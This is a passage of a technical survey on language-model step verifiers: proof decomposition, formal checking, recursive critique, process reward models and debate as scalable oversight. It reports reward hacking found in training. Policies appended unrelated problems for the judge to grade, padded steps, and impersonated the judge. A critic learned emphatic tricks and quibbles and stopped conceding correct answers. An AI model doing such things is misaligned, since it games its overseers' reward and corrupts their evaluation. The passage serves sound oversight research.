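| GPT-5.4 in agent software, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Full method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The full method accepted no flawed proofs, but it judged no more proofs correctly overall than the simpler agent, which checked one sentence at a time without sorting the premises. Sorting the premises caught one more flawed proof but also rejected one more sound one. With so few proofs, neither difference means much. A method that accepts a quarter of all flawed proofs would reject ten in a row about 6% of the time. In ten further runs on a shortened version of one flawed proof, the agent accepted the bad step once.

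Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun only asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects the model had learned from online discussions of these public problems. That may be right, but these proofs may also not be hard enough to need detailed step files.

### Sound proofs that omit a premise

The three sound proofs that the agent rejected all relied on unstated conventions. Two of them divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem calls positive semidefinite, which allows those entries to be zero. Version B has the same gap, but here experts in the field would supply the missing premise that the entries are positive.

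The third proof assumes that a group is linear (representable by matrices), as specialists on the problem do. When Sun added this assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent verified the proof. In a successful run, it judged one step too coarse and split it into three, after which most of the OPEN steps depended on just two outside results. It marked one step FLAWED because of a published theorem, then withdrew the verdict when it realized the theorem concerned a different construction. Once it had supported the two results, the remaining steps followed. The sketch may also have helped, so the missing assumption may not have been the only obstacle.

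Whether such rejections are mistakes depends on the reader. A specialist would find these proofs complete, but a student who didn't know the conventions would be missing a premise.

Pseudo-Formalization, the rewriting method of Barkallah and colleagues, handles omissions more explicitly. Its verifier classifies each objection as a genuine gap, a routine omission or an error that a small local correction would fix. Another call to the model, the calibrator, then decides which objections count against the original proof.

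### Rewriting a proof as separate modules

In Pseudo-Formalization, a language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary mathematical language. The model also compares the rewrite with the original, because the rewrite could hide a mistake by correcting it. The verifier then reads one module at a time and assumes that the results cited in it are true, since those results have their own modules.

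In one example, a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem proves that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative −d, then uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The rewrite puts the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it, and the verifier catches the mismatch.

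On Hard2Verify, the method found about as many errors as direct judging, in which one call reads the whole solution and gives a verdict on every step, but it raised fewer false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues then changed parts of the method to see what produced the gain:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| One call per original step, whole solution visible | Needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many errors as direct judging found in one call |
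| One call per original step, only the problem visible | Found fewer errors and raised more false alarms than with the whole solution visible |
| Modular rewrite, checked in a single call | Better than direct judging |
| Full method without the calibrator's review | Worse than direct judging |

The average solution had 9.3 steps and 9.9 modules, so making many small checks doesn't explain the gain. The rewrite with stated premises helps even when the verifier reads it all at once. The poor result without the calibrator's review suggests that the verifier raises many unfounded objections when it sees only one module.

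### Checking some of the claims with a program

Once a solution has been split into small claims, a program can check some of them. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates solutions into a simple formal language. A COMPUTE step contains an expression that a program evaluates. A DEDUCE step names its premises and a rule of inference, and an ASSUME step cites something from the problem. A language model audits both of these. The program also checks that every premise refers to something already established.

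A language model extracts the facts and constraints from the problem before the translator is given the solution. Otherwise the translator might leave out a condition that the solution violates. In version C, evaluating the calculation would expose x = 6. In version B the calculation is right, so the audit would have to detect the missing premise.

VeryTrace sends the errors it finds back to the model that wrote the solution, for up to five rounds of repair. In the results below, a Qwen reasoning model performed every step, including the audits.

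| Task | Without VeryTrace | With VeryTrace | Share of COMPUTE checks done by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 competition problems | 83.3% | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 89.3% | 62% to 71% |
| Working out family relationships | 36.0% | 70.0% | 2.8% |

The AIME gain is two problems out of 30, and accuracy was only 83.3% when Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks with audits. On family relationships, a simpler method in which the model questions its own draft reached 70.3%. These scores measure checking and repair together. When used only as a verifier, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench.

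Lean, a language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs, can verify deductions as well as calculations, but it checks only the statement it receives. A translator working on version B might write "if x² = 5x and x is not 0, then x = 5". Lean would confirm this, and the confirmation would say nothing about the original step, which never assumed that x is not 0. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, therefore have a language model score how faithful each Lean statement is:

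faithfulness = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score

Each score runs from 0 to 1. If the conclusion scores 0.25 and the others score 1, the faithfulness is 0.5. When the faithfulness or one of its main components is too low, the system revises the statement. Each small claim ends up as passed, refuted or inconclusive, and inconclusive plays much the same role as OPEN.

With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, on 81.4% of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72.3% for direct judging. On 200 university-level problems, FaithSieve scored 84.5% and direct judging 75.0%. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to train step judges, with proofs in which each sentence of explanation matches one small Lean step.

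### Costs and steps that resist splitting

More checks take more compute and create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a verifier wrongly objects to 2% of sound claims, independently, and rejects a proof after any objection. A sound proof with 20 claims passes 67% of the time. If the verifier splits each claim into three and still wrongly objects to 2% of the pieces, the proof passes only 30% of the time. Restoring the 67% pass rate would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% on the pieces. Rechecking each objection, as in Sun's re-examination of FLAWED steps or the calibrator in Pseudo-Formalization, therefore matters more as the pieces get smaller.

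The number of calls in VeryTrace grows in proportion to the number of steps. Finding premises can take more calls. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked about every pair of steps separately, a 20-step solution required 190 questions. On correct GSM8K solutions, asking this way raised the share of premises GPT-4o found from 93.7% to 99.0%, but lowered the share of its listed premises that were real from 89.4% to 75.3%. FaithSieve saves computation by giving every small claim a quick risk score and closely checking only the earliest suspicious claim and a few before it. An error with a low risk score may therefore never be checked closely.

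Some steps don't divide into standard inferences. VeryTrace classes these as "direct deduction", and the language model judges each one as a whole, much as it would without the formal language. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their small set of rules forces some reasoning into these coarse steps.

A proof by contradiction causes a different difficulty because it assumes something false on purpose. In the extra runs on the shortened proof, the reason Sun's agent gave for its FLAWED verdicts was that the step contradicted the local context. The step was wrong, but the contradiction didn't show that, since a proof by contradiction is supposed to reach one. The verifier has to check whether the contradiction follows from the assumption.

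## Checking the verifier's own judgment

Sun's agent re-examines every step it has marked FLAWED, and the calibrator in Pseudo-Formalization reviews the verifier's objections. Both are forms of recursive verification, in which the result of one check becomes the input or the object of another.

The second check is harder when the verifier has accepted a step than when it has rejected one. Suppose the verifier rejects the division in version A of the solution to x² = 5x because x might be 0. A reviewer only has to look for a line that rules out 0, and step 2 does so. Now suppose the verifier accepts the division in version B as standard algebra. The reviewer has no suspected error to examine and must find the missing case without a hint, which the verifier failed to do.

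### Criticizing a critique

Checking a solution is often easier than writing one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that criticizing a critique is also easier than criticizing the solution, and that each further level of critique is easier again. They compare this to a manager who evaluates a subordinate's assessment without going through all the details.

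In their experiments, a critic compares two answers to a question and then gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads two of these critiques as well as the original answers, and a third-level critic reads two second-level critiques. Every critic tries to get the answer right, unlike the opponents in a debate. The critics judge whole answers, not individual steps.

Thirty-two people with bachelor's degrees worked on 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. A second-level critique takes five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and itself), so the fair comparison is with a majority vote that takes about as much effort.

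| Subject | One answer | One critique | Second-level critique | Best vote at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, but voting produced most of the same gain. The second-level critique's lead over voting ranged from zero to four points, and one question is worth 1.6 points. The timings are better evidence that second-level critique is "easier", since it took less time than first-level critique in every subject except mathematics. The team tried a third level in English and mathematics, and accuracy rose again, to 67.2% and 93.8%.

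The third level was less useful when people reviewed language models' work. Here the questions were harder, and Qwen2.5 models wrote the answers and all the critiques except the last.

| Task and model | Critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B model | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
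| English, 72B model | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People working alone got 43.8% in mathematics and 34.4% in English, so reading the models' work helped them a lot. But the third level did worse than the second in three of the four settings. The differences are small enough that a few questions could account for them.

In tests without human participants, extra levels of critique generally helped a 7-billion-parameter critic supervise a larger model. A critic stronger than the model it supervised did better by criticizing the answers directly, perhaps because the weaker model's self-critiques misled it. In a separate test, critiques at every level mostly did not improve on the accuracy of the models' first answers. The models tested, such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, date from 2024, and newer ones may be better critics.

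### Labeling steps by vote or by critique

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025; method first released as SPARK) compares voting and criticism as ways to label individual steps without annotators or an answer key. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and the larger Qwen3-32B verified them.

For the step-level vote, Qwen3-32B writes 16 independent verifications of a solution, and the majority verdict on each step becomes its label. The training example is picked at random from the verifications that match the majority on every step. For the critique method, the model writes one verification, critiques it for missed errors, wrongly rejected steps and faulty reasoning, and then merges the verification and critique into a revised verification. This takes three model calls, compared with 16 for the vote.

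The team trained two PRMs from Qwen2.5-14B on each set of labels. One outputs only verdicts, and the other writes its reasons before each verdict. These are their F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Source of the labels | Verdicts only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One verification, then critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
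| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verifier that knows the right answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Criticizing a single verification added about two points. Criticizing one that had already won a vote barely changed the first PRM's score and lowered the second's. GPT-4o scored 61.9 as a verifier without this training.

The step-level vote also beat the verifier that was given the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer biases the verifier toward accepting flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejecting sound steps in solutions that don't. They labeled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The step-level vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single verification.

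Like a binary human label, the majority verdict doesn't record disagreement. A step that nine verifications accept and seven reject gets the same label as one that all 16 accept.

### Training a policy with these PRMs

Rahman and colleagues then used the PRMs trained on step-level votes as rewards for a policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem. In the main version, a solution earns 1 if the PRM's final verdict is that it is correct and 0 if not, and training compares it with the rest of its group:

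advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5% |
| Answer key | 43.9% |
| PRM, verdicts only | 44.1% |
| PRM with written reasons | 47.4% |

The PRM with written reasons was the better reward even though it had scored lower on ProcessBench. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the policy trained with this PRM beat the one trained with the answer key on all six sets.

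The policy also learned to cheat, at first by ending its solution with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged that problem instead of the original one, and test accuracy fell almost to zero. The team prevented this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

Using the step verdicts in the reward created other openings. One version was

reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

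Under this rule, a ten-step solution with two wrong steps can raise its fraction of correct steps from 80% to 90% by adding ten trivial steps. The policy learned to split simple arithmetic into extra steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Under another rule, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

The most successful rule reinforced only the correct steps in solutions with a positive advantage and discouraged only the wrong steps in solutions with a negative advantage. It reached 44.0% on three of the problem sets, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. This rule, too, led to padding unless the team penalized extra steps.

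### Teaching a verifier to reconsider

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a second check in the verifier's own text. Qwen2.5-72B critiques one step, then writes a second critique that either tests the step in a different way or looks for flaws in the first critique. It then merges the two into a text that reads as if the writer had paused to reconsider.

The problems and human labels came from PRM800K, with neutral steps counted as correct. The team sampled 16 second critiques per step, chose one that agreed with the human label, and kept a solution only if every step had such a critique. In the data they kept, the first critique had wrongly accepted 565 of 4,100 incorrect steps (14%) and wrongly rejected 738 of 23,706 correct ones (3%). The second critique fixed all of these errors because the team had removed the cases where it didn't, so these counts don't measure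 how often a second critique helps or harms when no human label is available.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,500 merged critiques raised its average F1 on six test sets from 34.1 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 63.5 with continuation labels and 67.1 with human labels. On ProcessBench alone, the best version averages 66.3, close to the 67.5 of ScalePRM, which uses a model twice as large. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the second critique.

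A verifier can reconsider a step and still misjudge it. In one published example, the problem asks for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. Step 3 claims that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². For n = 0, the product is 2, but the remainder of 2² is 4. The trained DeepCritic model calculates the product correctly, but compares it with 2¹ instead of 2² and accepts the pattern. It also objects that step 3 gives the wrong remainder for 2⁸, although that step doesn't give one.

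### Whether an objection is real

Most tests score only the verifier's verdict, so they don't penalize an invented objection when the verdict is right. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which a verifier correctly rejects a solution that counts 54 cases instead of 48, but its feedback contradicts itself about the student's logic and never explains the miscount.

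Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, identified this weakness in the training of their proof verifier. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Its reward depended on how close this score, s′, was to an expert's score, s:

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier therefore earned the full reward for giving a bad proof 0, even if it invented the reason. To prevent this, the team had experts grade a sample of the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, which is 0 if every objection is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are.

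The average grade from the meta-verifier rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But training had rewarded the verifier for raising these grades, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the objections improved.

The meta-verifier catches false objections but not missed errors. It is instructed to treat a review that finds no errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious ones. A review that accepted version B would therefore pass. During training, the expert's score makes up for this, because the verifier gets no reward for giving 1 to a proof that the expert scored 0.

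New proofs have no expert score, so the team runs the verifier on each one many times and uses votes from the meta-verifier to check every analysis that reports a problem. The proof receives the lowest score given by any analysis, as long as enough analyses with that score are confirmed. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof receives a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. This procedure replaced human annotators in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

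*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model judges a specific objection. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.68 on whole research-level proofs and 0.90 on individual proposed errors. The two tests use different items, so the gap doesn't measure difficulty alone, but it is consistent with reviewing an objection being easier than searching for an error.

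OSVerify, a system from Nie and colleagues, searches for errors in the full solution and in progressively smaller parts of it. A validator then classifies each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial. Minor errors include omissions such as an unstated condition, though Nie and colleagues note that what counts as minor depends on the task, since a proof sketch can tolerate more than a production system. With false rejections of sound solutions held to 5%, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of flawed solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, compared with 38.4% for a vote on whole solutions. Training the validator raised OSVerify's rate to 89.6%.

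### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, accept a solution only if it passes their verifier five times. Suppose the same rule is applied to a single step, and each check independently misses a wrong step 30% of the time and rejects a sound step 10% of the time. A wrong step would then pass all five checks with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and a sound step would pass with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

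| Rule | Wrong steps accepted | Sound steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 90% |
| Majority of five checks | 16% | 99% |
| All five checks must accept | 0.24% | 59% |
| All five must accept, with a review of each objection | 0.69% | 90% |

If the reviewer dismisses 80% of false objections and 10% of real ones, as in the last row, the false-rejection rate per check falls from 10% to 2%, while the miss rate rises from 30% to 37%. Reviewing objections can therefore be worthwhile even if the reviewer sometimes dismisses a real one.

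False alarms add up over a solution, as they do in proofs split into small claims. With five checks per step, a sound ten-step solution passes all 50 checks only 0.5% of the time, or 36% of the time with the review. Ambiguous steps are rejected even more often. If a verifier rejects a division with an unstated condition in half of its checks, the step passes all five about 3% of the time.

False alarms do less harm in Huang and Yang's system because the model that wrote the solution can revise it after an objection, so the solution isn't lost. An optional review also deletes mistaken objections from the verifier's report. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models, but Huang and Yang give no error rates for the verifier.

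### Shared blind spots

Repeated checks by one model are not independent. Suppose the 30% miss rate has two sources. The model never notices one fifth of the errors, and it misses each of the others 12.5% of the time. One check still misses 30% overall, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Five checks now miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 0.20

or 20% instead of 0.24%, and no number of further checks brings this below 20%. If a model never considers division by zero, then 64 of its verifications will accept version B as readily as one. A review by the same model is likely to have the same gap.

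Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, give figures that point the same way. Their method rejects a proof if any check objects. The best version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, for up to seven checks. They tested it with GPT-5 mini on 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems:

| Method | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted |
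|---|---|---|
| One check | 91.7% | About 34% |
| Up to seven checks | 85.0% | 18.4% |
| Seven independent checks (calculated) | 55% | 0.05% |

The real method kept far more sound solutions than independent checks would have, but also let through far more flawed ones. The difference doesn't measure the overlap exactly, because checking a quarter of a proof isn't the same as repeating a check of the whole. Nie and colleagues found a similar limit when they simply repeated the same check. As they added votes, the share of flawed solutions they could reject at a fixed false-rejection rate rose and then leveled off.

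### What the chain of checks rests on

The chain of checks has to end in outside evidence, because another check by the same model can't establish that the previous one was right. DeepCritic uses human step labels, and DeepSeekMath-V2 uses experts' scores for proofs and for analyses of proofs. Experts also graded the finished DeepSeekMath-V2 system's best proofs, giving it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares the errors a verifier reports with a reference list of the real ones.

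ScalePRM uses no outside labels to create its training data, so the data is only as good as Qwen3-32B's judgment. The evidence that it is good enough comes from human labels and answer keys. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement alone, treating the most common of the policy's 16 answers as correct. This worked about as well as the answer key at first, but it collapsed after 150 training steps because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

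For research problems, Nie and colleagues treat expert review as the final check and use the verifier to reduce the experts' workload. If a share p of the candidate solutions is valid, the average number that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / ( p(1 − F) )

where R is the share of invalid solutions the verifier rejects and F is the share of valid ones it rejects. Suppose one candidate in 20 is valid and F is 5%. At the Putnam rejection rates, experts would read about 13 solutions per valid one after voting, 7 after OSVerify, and 3 after OSVerify with the trained validator.

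Expert labels can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues re-examined 20 solutions that graders had marked as correct and GPT-5 mini had rejected. Ten contained critical errors that the graders had missed. Six of GPT-5 mini's other objections concerned typos or small errors that were easy to fix, and only four were baseless. Huang and colleagues say that whether a solution with such minor errors counts as wrong depends on subjective criteria, so more checks would not settle those six cases. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless.

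## Debate over whether a step is correct

In a debate, one model attacks a reasoning step, another defends it, and a judge reads both cases and decides whether the step is correct. If a verifier has accepted a wrong step, the debate gives the judge an objection to examine. The judge can be a person or a weaker model that couldn't have settled the step alone, so debate is a popular idea in scalable oversight, the study of how weaker supervisors can check stronger AI systems. A critique without an opponent also gives the judge an objection, but it doesn't include a defense of the step.

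The first step of version B is "Divide both sides by x, giving x = 5". The defender argues that the division is standard algebra and that 5 satisfies the equation. The opponent replies that the division fails when x is 0, which the solution never rules out, and that 0 also satisfies the equation because 0² = 5 × 0. A judge who had overlooked this case can check it in seconds. In the second round, the defender concedes that 0 is a solution but argues that the mistake comes in the next line, which claims that 5 is the only one. The opponent answers that the first step already says "giving x = 5" without the condition that x is not 0.

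The debate has exposed the missing solution, but the judge still needs a labeling rule to decide which line to blame.

### Debates that produce step labels

*Debate4MATH* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025) labels steps using debates between two copies of Qwen2.5-14B. One argues that a step is correct or beneficial, and the other argues that it is wrong or unhelpful. After two rounds, a smaller model, LLaMA-3-8B, picks the winner and gives a confidence between 0% and 100%. The winner's position becomes the label, and Zhang and Xiong treat the confidence as the probability that the label is right.

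In the published example, the problem is to find the values of k for which the equation x/(x + 1) + x/(x + 2) = kx has exactly two roots. The disputed step sets k = 0, which gives the root x = −3/2 in addition to the root x = 0 from an earlier step. Debater B called this case superfluous. The judge correctly sided with debater A, with 85% confidence, because 0 is one of the four values in the answer.

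The full dataset has 46,290 labeled steps, all from the official solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Those solutions should contain few errors, so most of the debates are probably about whether a correct step is useful. Both debaters can also be right about the same step. For example, "The equation can also be written 5x = x²" is correct, which supports debater A, but unhelpful, which supports debater B. The label doesn't show whether the judge based the decision on correctness or usefulness.

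The prompts also give the debaters and the judge the final answer. Rahman and colleagues found that knowing the answer biases a verifier toward accepting flawed steps in solutions that reach the correct answer. Zhang and Xiong don't compare their labels with human ones, so we don't know how accurate the labels are or whether labels given 85% confidence are right 85% of the time.

They then trained both debaters and the judge on this dataset to make a reward model, which holds a short debate about each step it scores. They compared it with other reward models on 500 MATH problems, first as a verifier for an existing policy, Llama-3-8B, and then as the reward for training that policy:

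| Reward model | Accuracy when used as a verifier | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | |
| ORM | 27.4% | 28.0% |
| PRM | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| Debate model | 25.8% | 45.1% |

The debate model was the weakest verifier but provided the best training reward, although its lead over Math-Shepherd was only 11 problems. The trained policy reached 83.4% on GSM8K. A third round of debate raised the verifier's accuracy on MATH by 0.2 points but used about 45% more tokens.

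Zhang and Xiong say that ordinary reward models can't evaluate ambiguous steps and don't understand context, and they present their model as a remedy for both problems. Their experiments don't test either claim, because they don't separate ambiguous steps from clear ones and because an ordinary PRM also reads the earlier steps.

### Planting errors for a critic to find

An opponent can also create training examples. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to play against each other. The "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step so that it contains an error. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, then writes a short analysis and a verdict. If the critic catches the error, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets −1; if it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

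Instead of a judge, this game uses a third model's continuations to check whether a rewritten step is wrong. The rewrite counts as an error only if the third model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewrite. This strict rule excludes many false errors, but it also excludes most ambiguous steps. For example, if the generator replaced "Now suppose x is not 0" in version A with "Now look for other solutions", the third model would usually still get the right answer, so the game would discard the rewrite.

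Both players started with training on PRM800K, so the method needs human labels at first. Chen and colleagues then tested the critic on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, where guessing scores 50%:

| Critic | ProcessBench steps | PRM800K steps | DeltaBench steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| After one round | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| After two rounds | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
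| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 7B, no game | 75.2% | 71.4% | 50.9% |

DeltaBench contains long solutions from reasoning models. The ProcessBench column isn't comparable with the usual F1 scores, because the critic judged one selected step at a time and didn't have to find the first error.

The game improved the critic only when the generator and critic were evenly matched. After the first round, the new generator fooled the new critic 13.2% of the time, and adding data from those games lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench steps from 76.8% to 72.0%. Pairing the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, produced the final accuracy of 77.7%.

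When Qwen2.5-32B had to rewrite each step that the finished critic rejected during problem solving, its accuracy on MATH rose from 78.0% to 83.0%.

### Helping a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate improves a weaker judge's verdicts. Their judges ruled on whole answers, not individual steps. A strong model, called the proposer, answers a question. A critic, which is the same model in another role, reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why. The two exchange rebuttals, and then the judge decides whether the answer is correct.

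The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic. The team also tested shorter versions without the later speeches. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an update the following month, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing correct answers and for recognizing wrong ones.

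| Task | Debater and judge | Full debate | Critic's opening only | Proposer's defense only | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.6 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 83.3 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 79.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 73.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
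| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 69.0 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 74.6 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |

In code and logic, debate clearly beat consultancy for three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference for the other two. The critic's opening accounted for almost all of the gain. For the three pairings that improved, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted.

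In mathematics, debate with the gpt-oss models beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did no better than letting the judge read the answer alone. Consultancy was a weak baseline because hearing only the proposer's defense made judges too willing to agree. On code, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the larger Qwen pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checks what the critic says. They reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. In the pairings that improved, judges did so 91% to 100% of the time in debates. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, where it mostly summarized the critic's opinion.

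Even the more careful judges may have relied too much on the critic. In the update, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The cases the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. A commenter objected that the method is a grader with extra help rather than an adversarial debate. The team agreed that it isn't adversarial, because the critic can choose to support the answer.

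### Using debate to train a policy

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate as the reward in reinforcement learning. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts take the place of an answer key. One policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays two roles. As Alice it solves a competition problem, and as Bob it criticizes Alice's solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. The rewards are

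Alice's reward = r and Bob's reward = 1 − r

where r is the share of votes for Alice. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the model judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, with the model judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, with an answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the model judge and the answer key. The first row combines three runs and the second combines four, while the answer-key result comes from a single run.

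The larger benefit of including Bob came after accuracy peaked. When Alice trained alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob. When Alice trained with Bob, this behavior didn't develop, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

Bob learned different tricks, such as using bold type and emphatic language. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same experiments, reports that without a limit on critique length, Bob fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. The main runs therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors.

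Bob also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This rarely won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a few. An objection that sways two votes out of eight gives Bob a reward of 0.25, so Bob can gain reward by raising an ambiguity even when it doesn't affect the answer. Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end Bob rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions.

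Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because they keep only Alice's first response after training. They would even let Bob lie if this made Alice's solutions better. The same argument doesn't work for labeling steps, because the verdict of each debate goes straight into the training data.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether letting Alice reply to the critique helps. The reply made no difference with the standard judge, in line with the finding that rebuttals add little. It helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words.

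In another experiment, Alice trained without Bob and had to write short numbered steps, which should have been easier for the judge to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the ordinary baseline, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics. In a separate experiment, the team trained Bob using the right answers. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

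The judge in these experiments rules only on the final answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who finds a flawed step may still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is right. A judge who ruled on the step itself could stop after finding the flaw.

### Debating only the disputed steps

Debating every step takes a lot of computation, and most steps aren't in dispute. *CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) samples several solutions from one model with 8 billion parameters and holds a debate only where two solutions make incompatible claims. The tasks are diagnosing faults in ventilation systems, diagnosing patients and analyzing legal cases.

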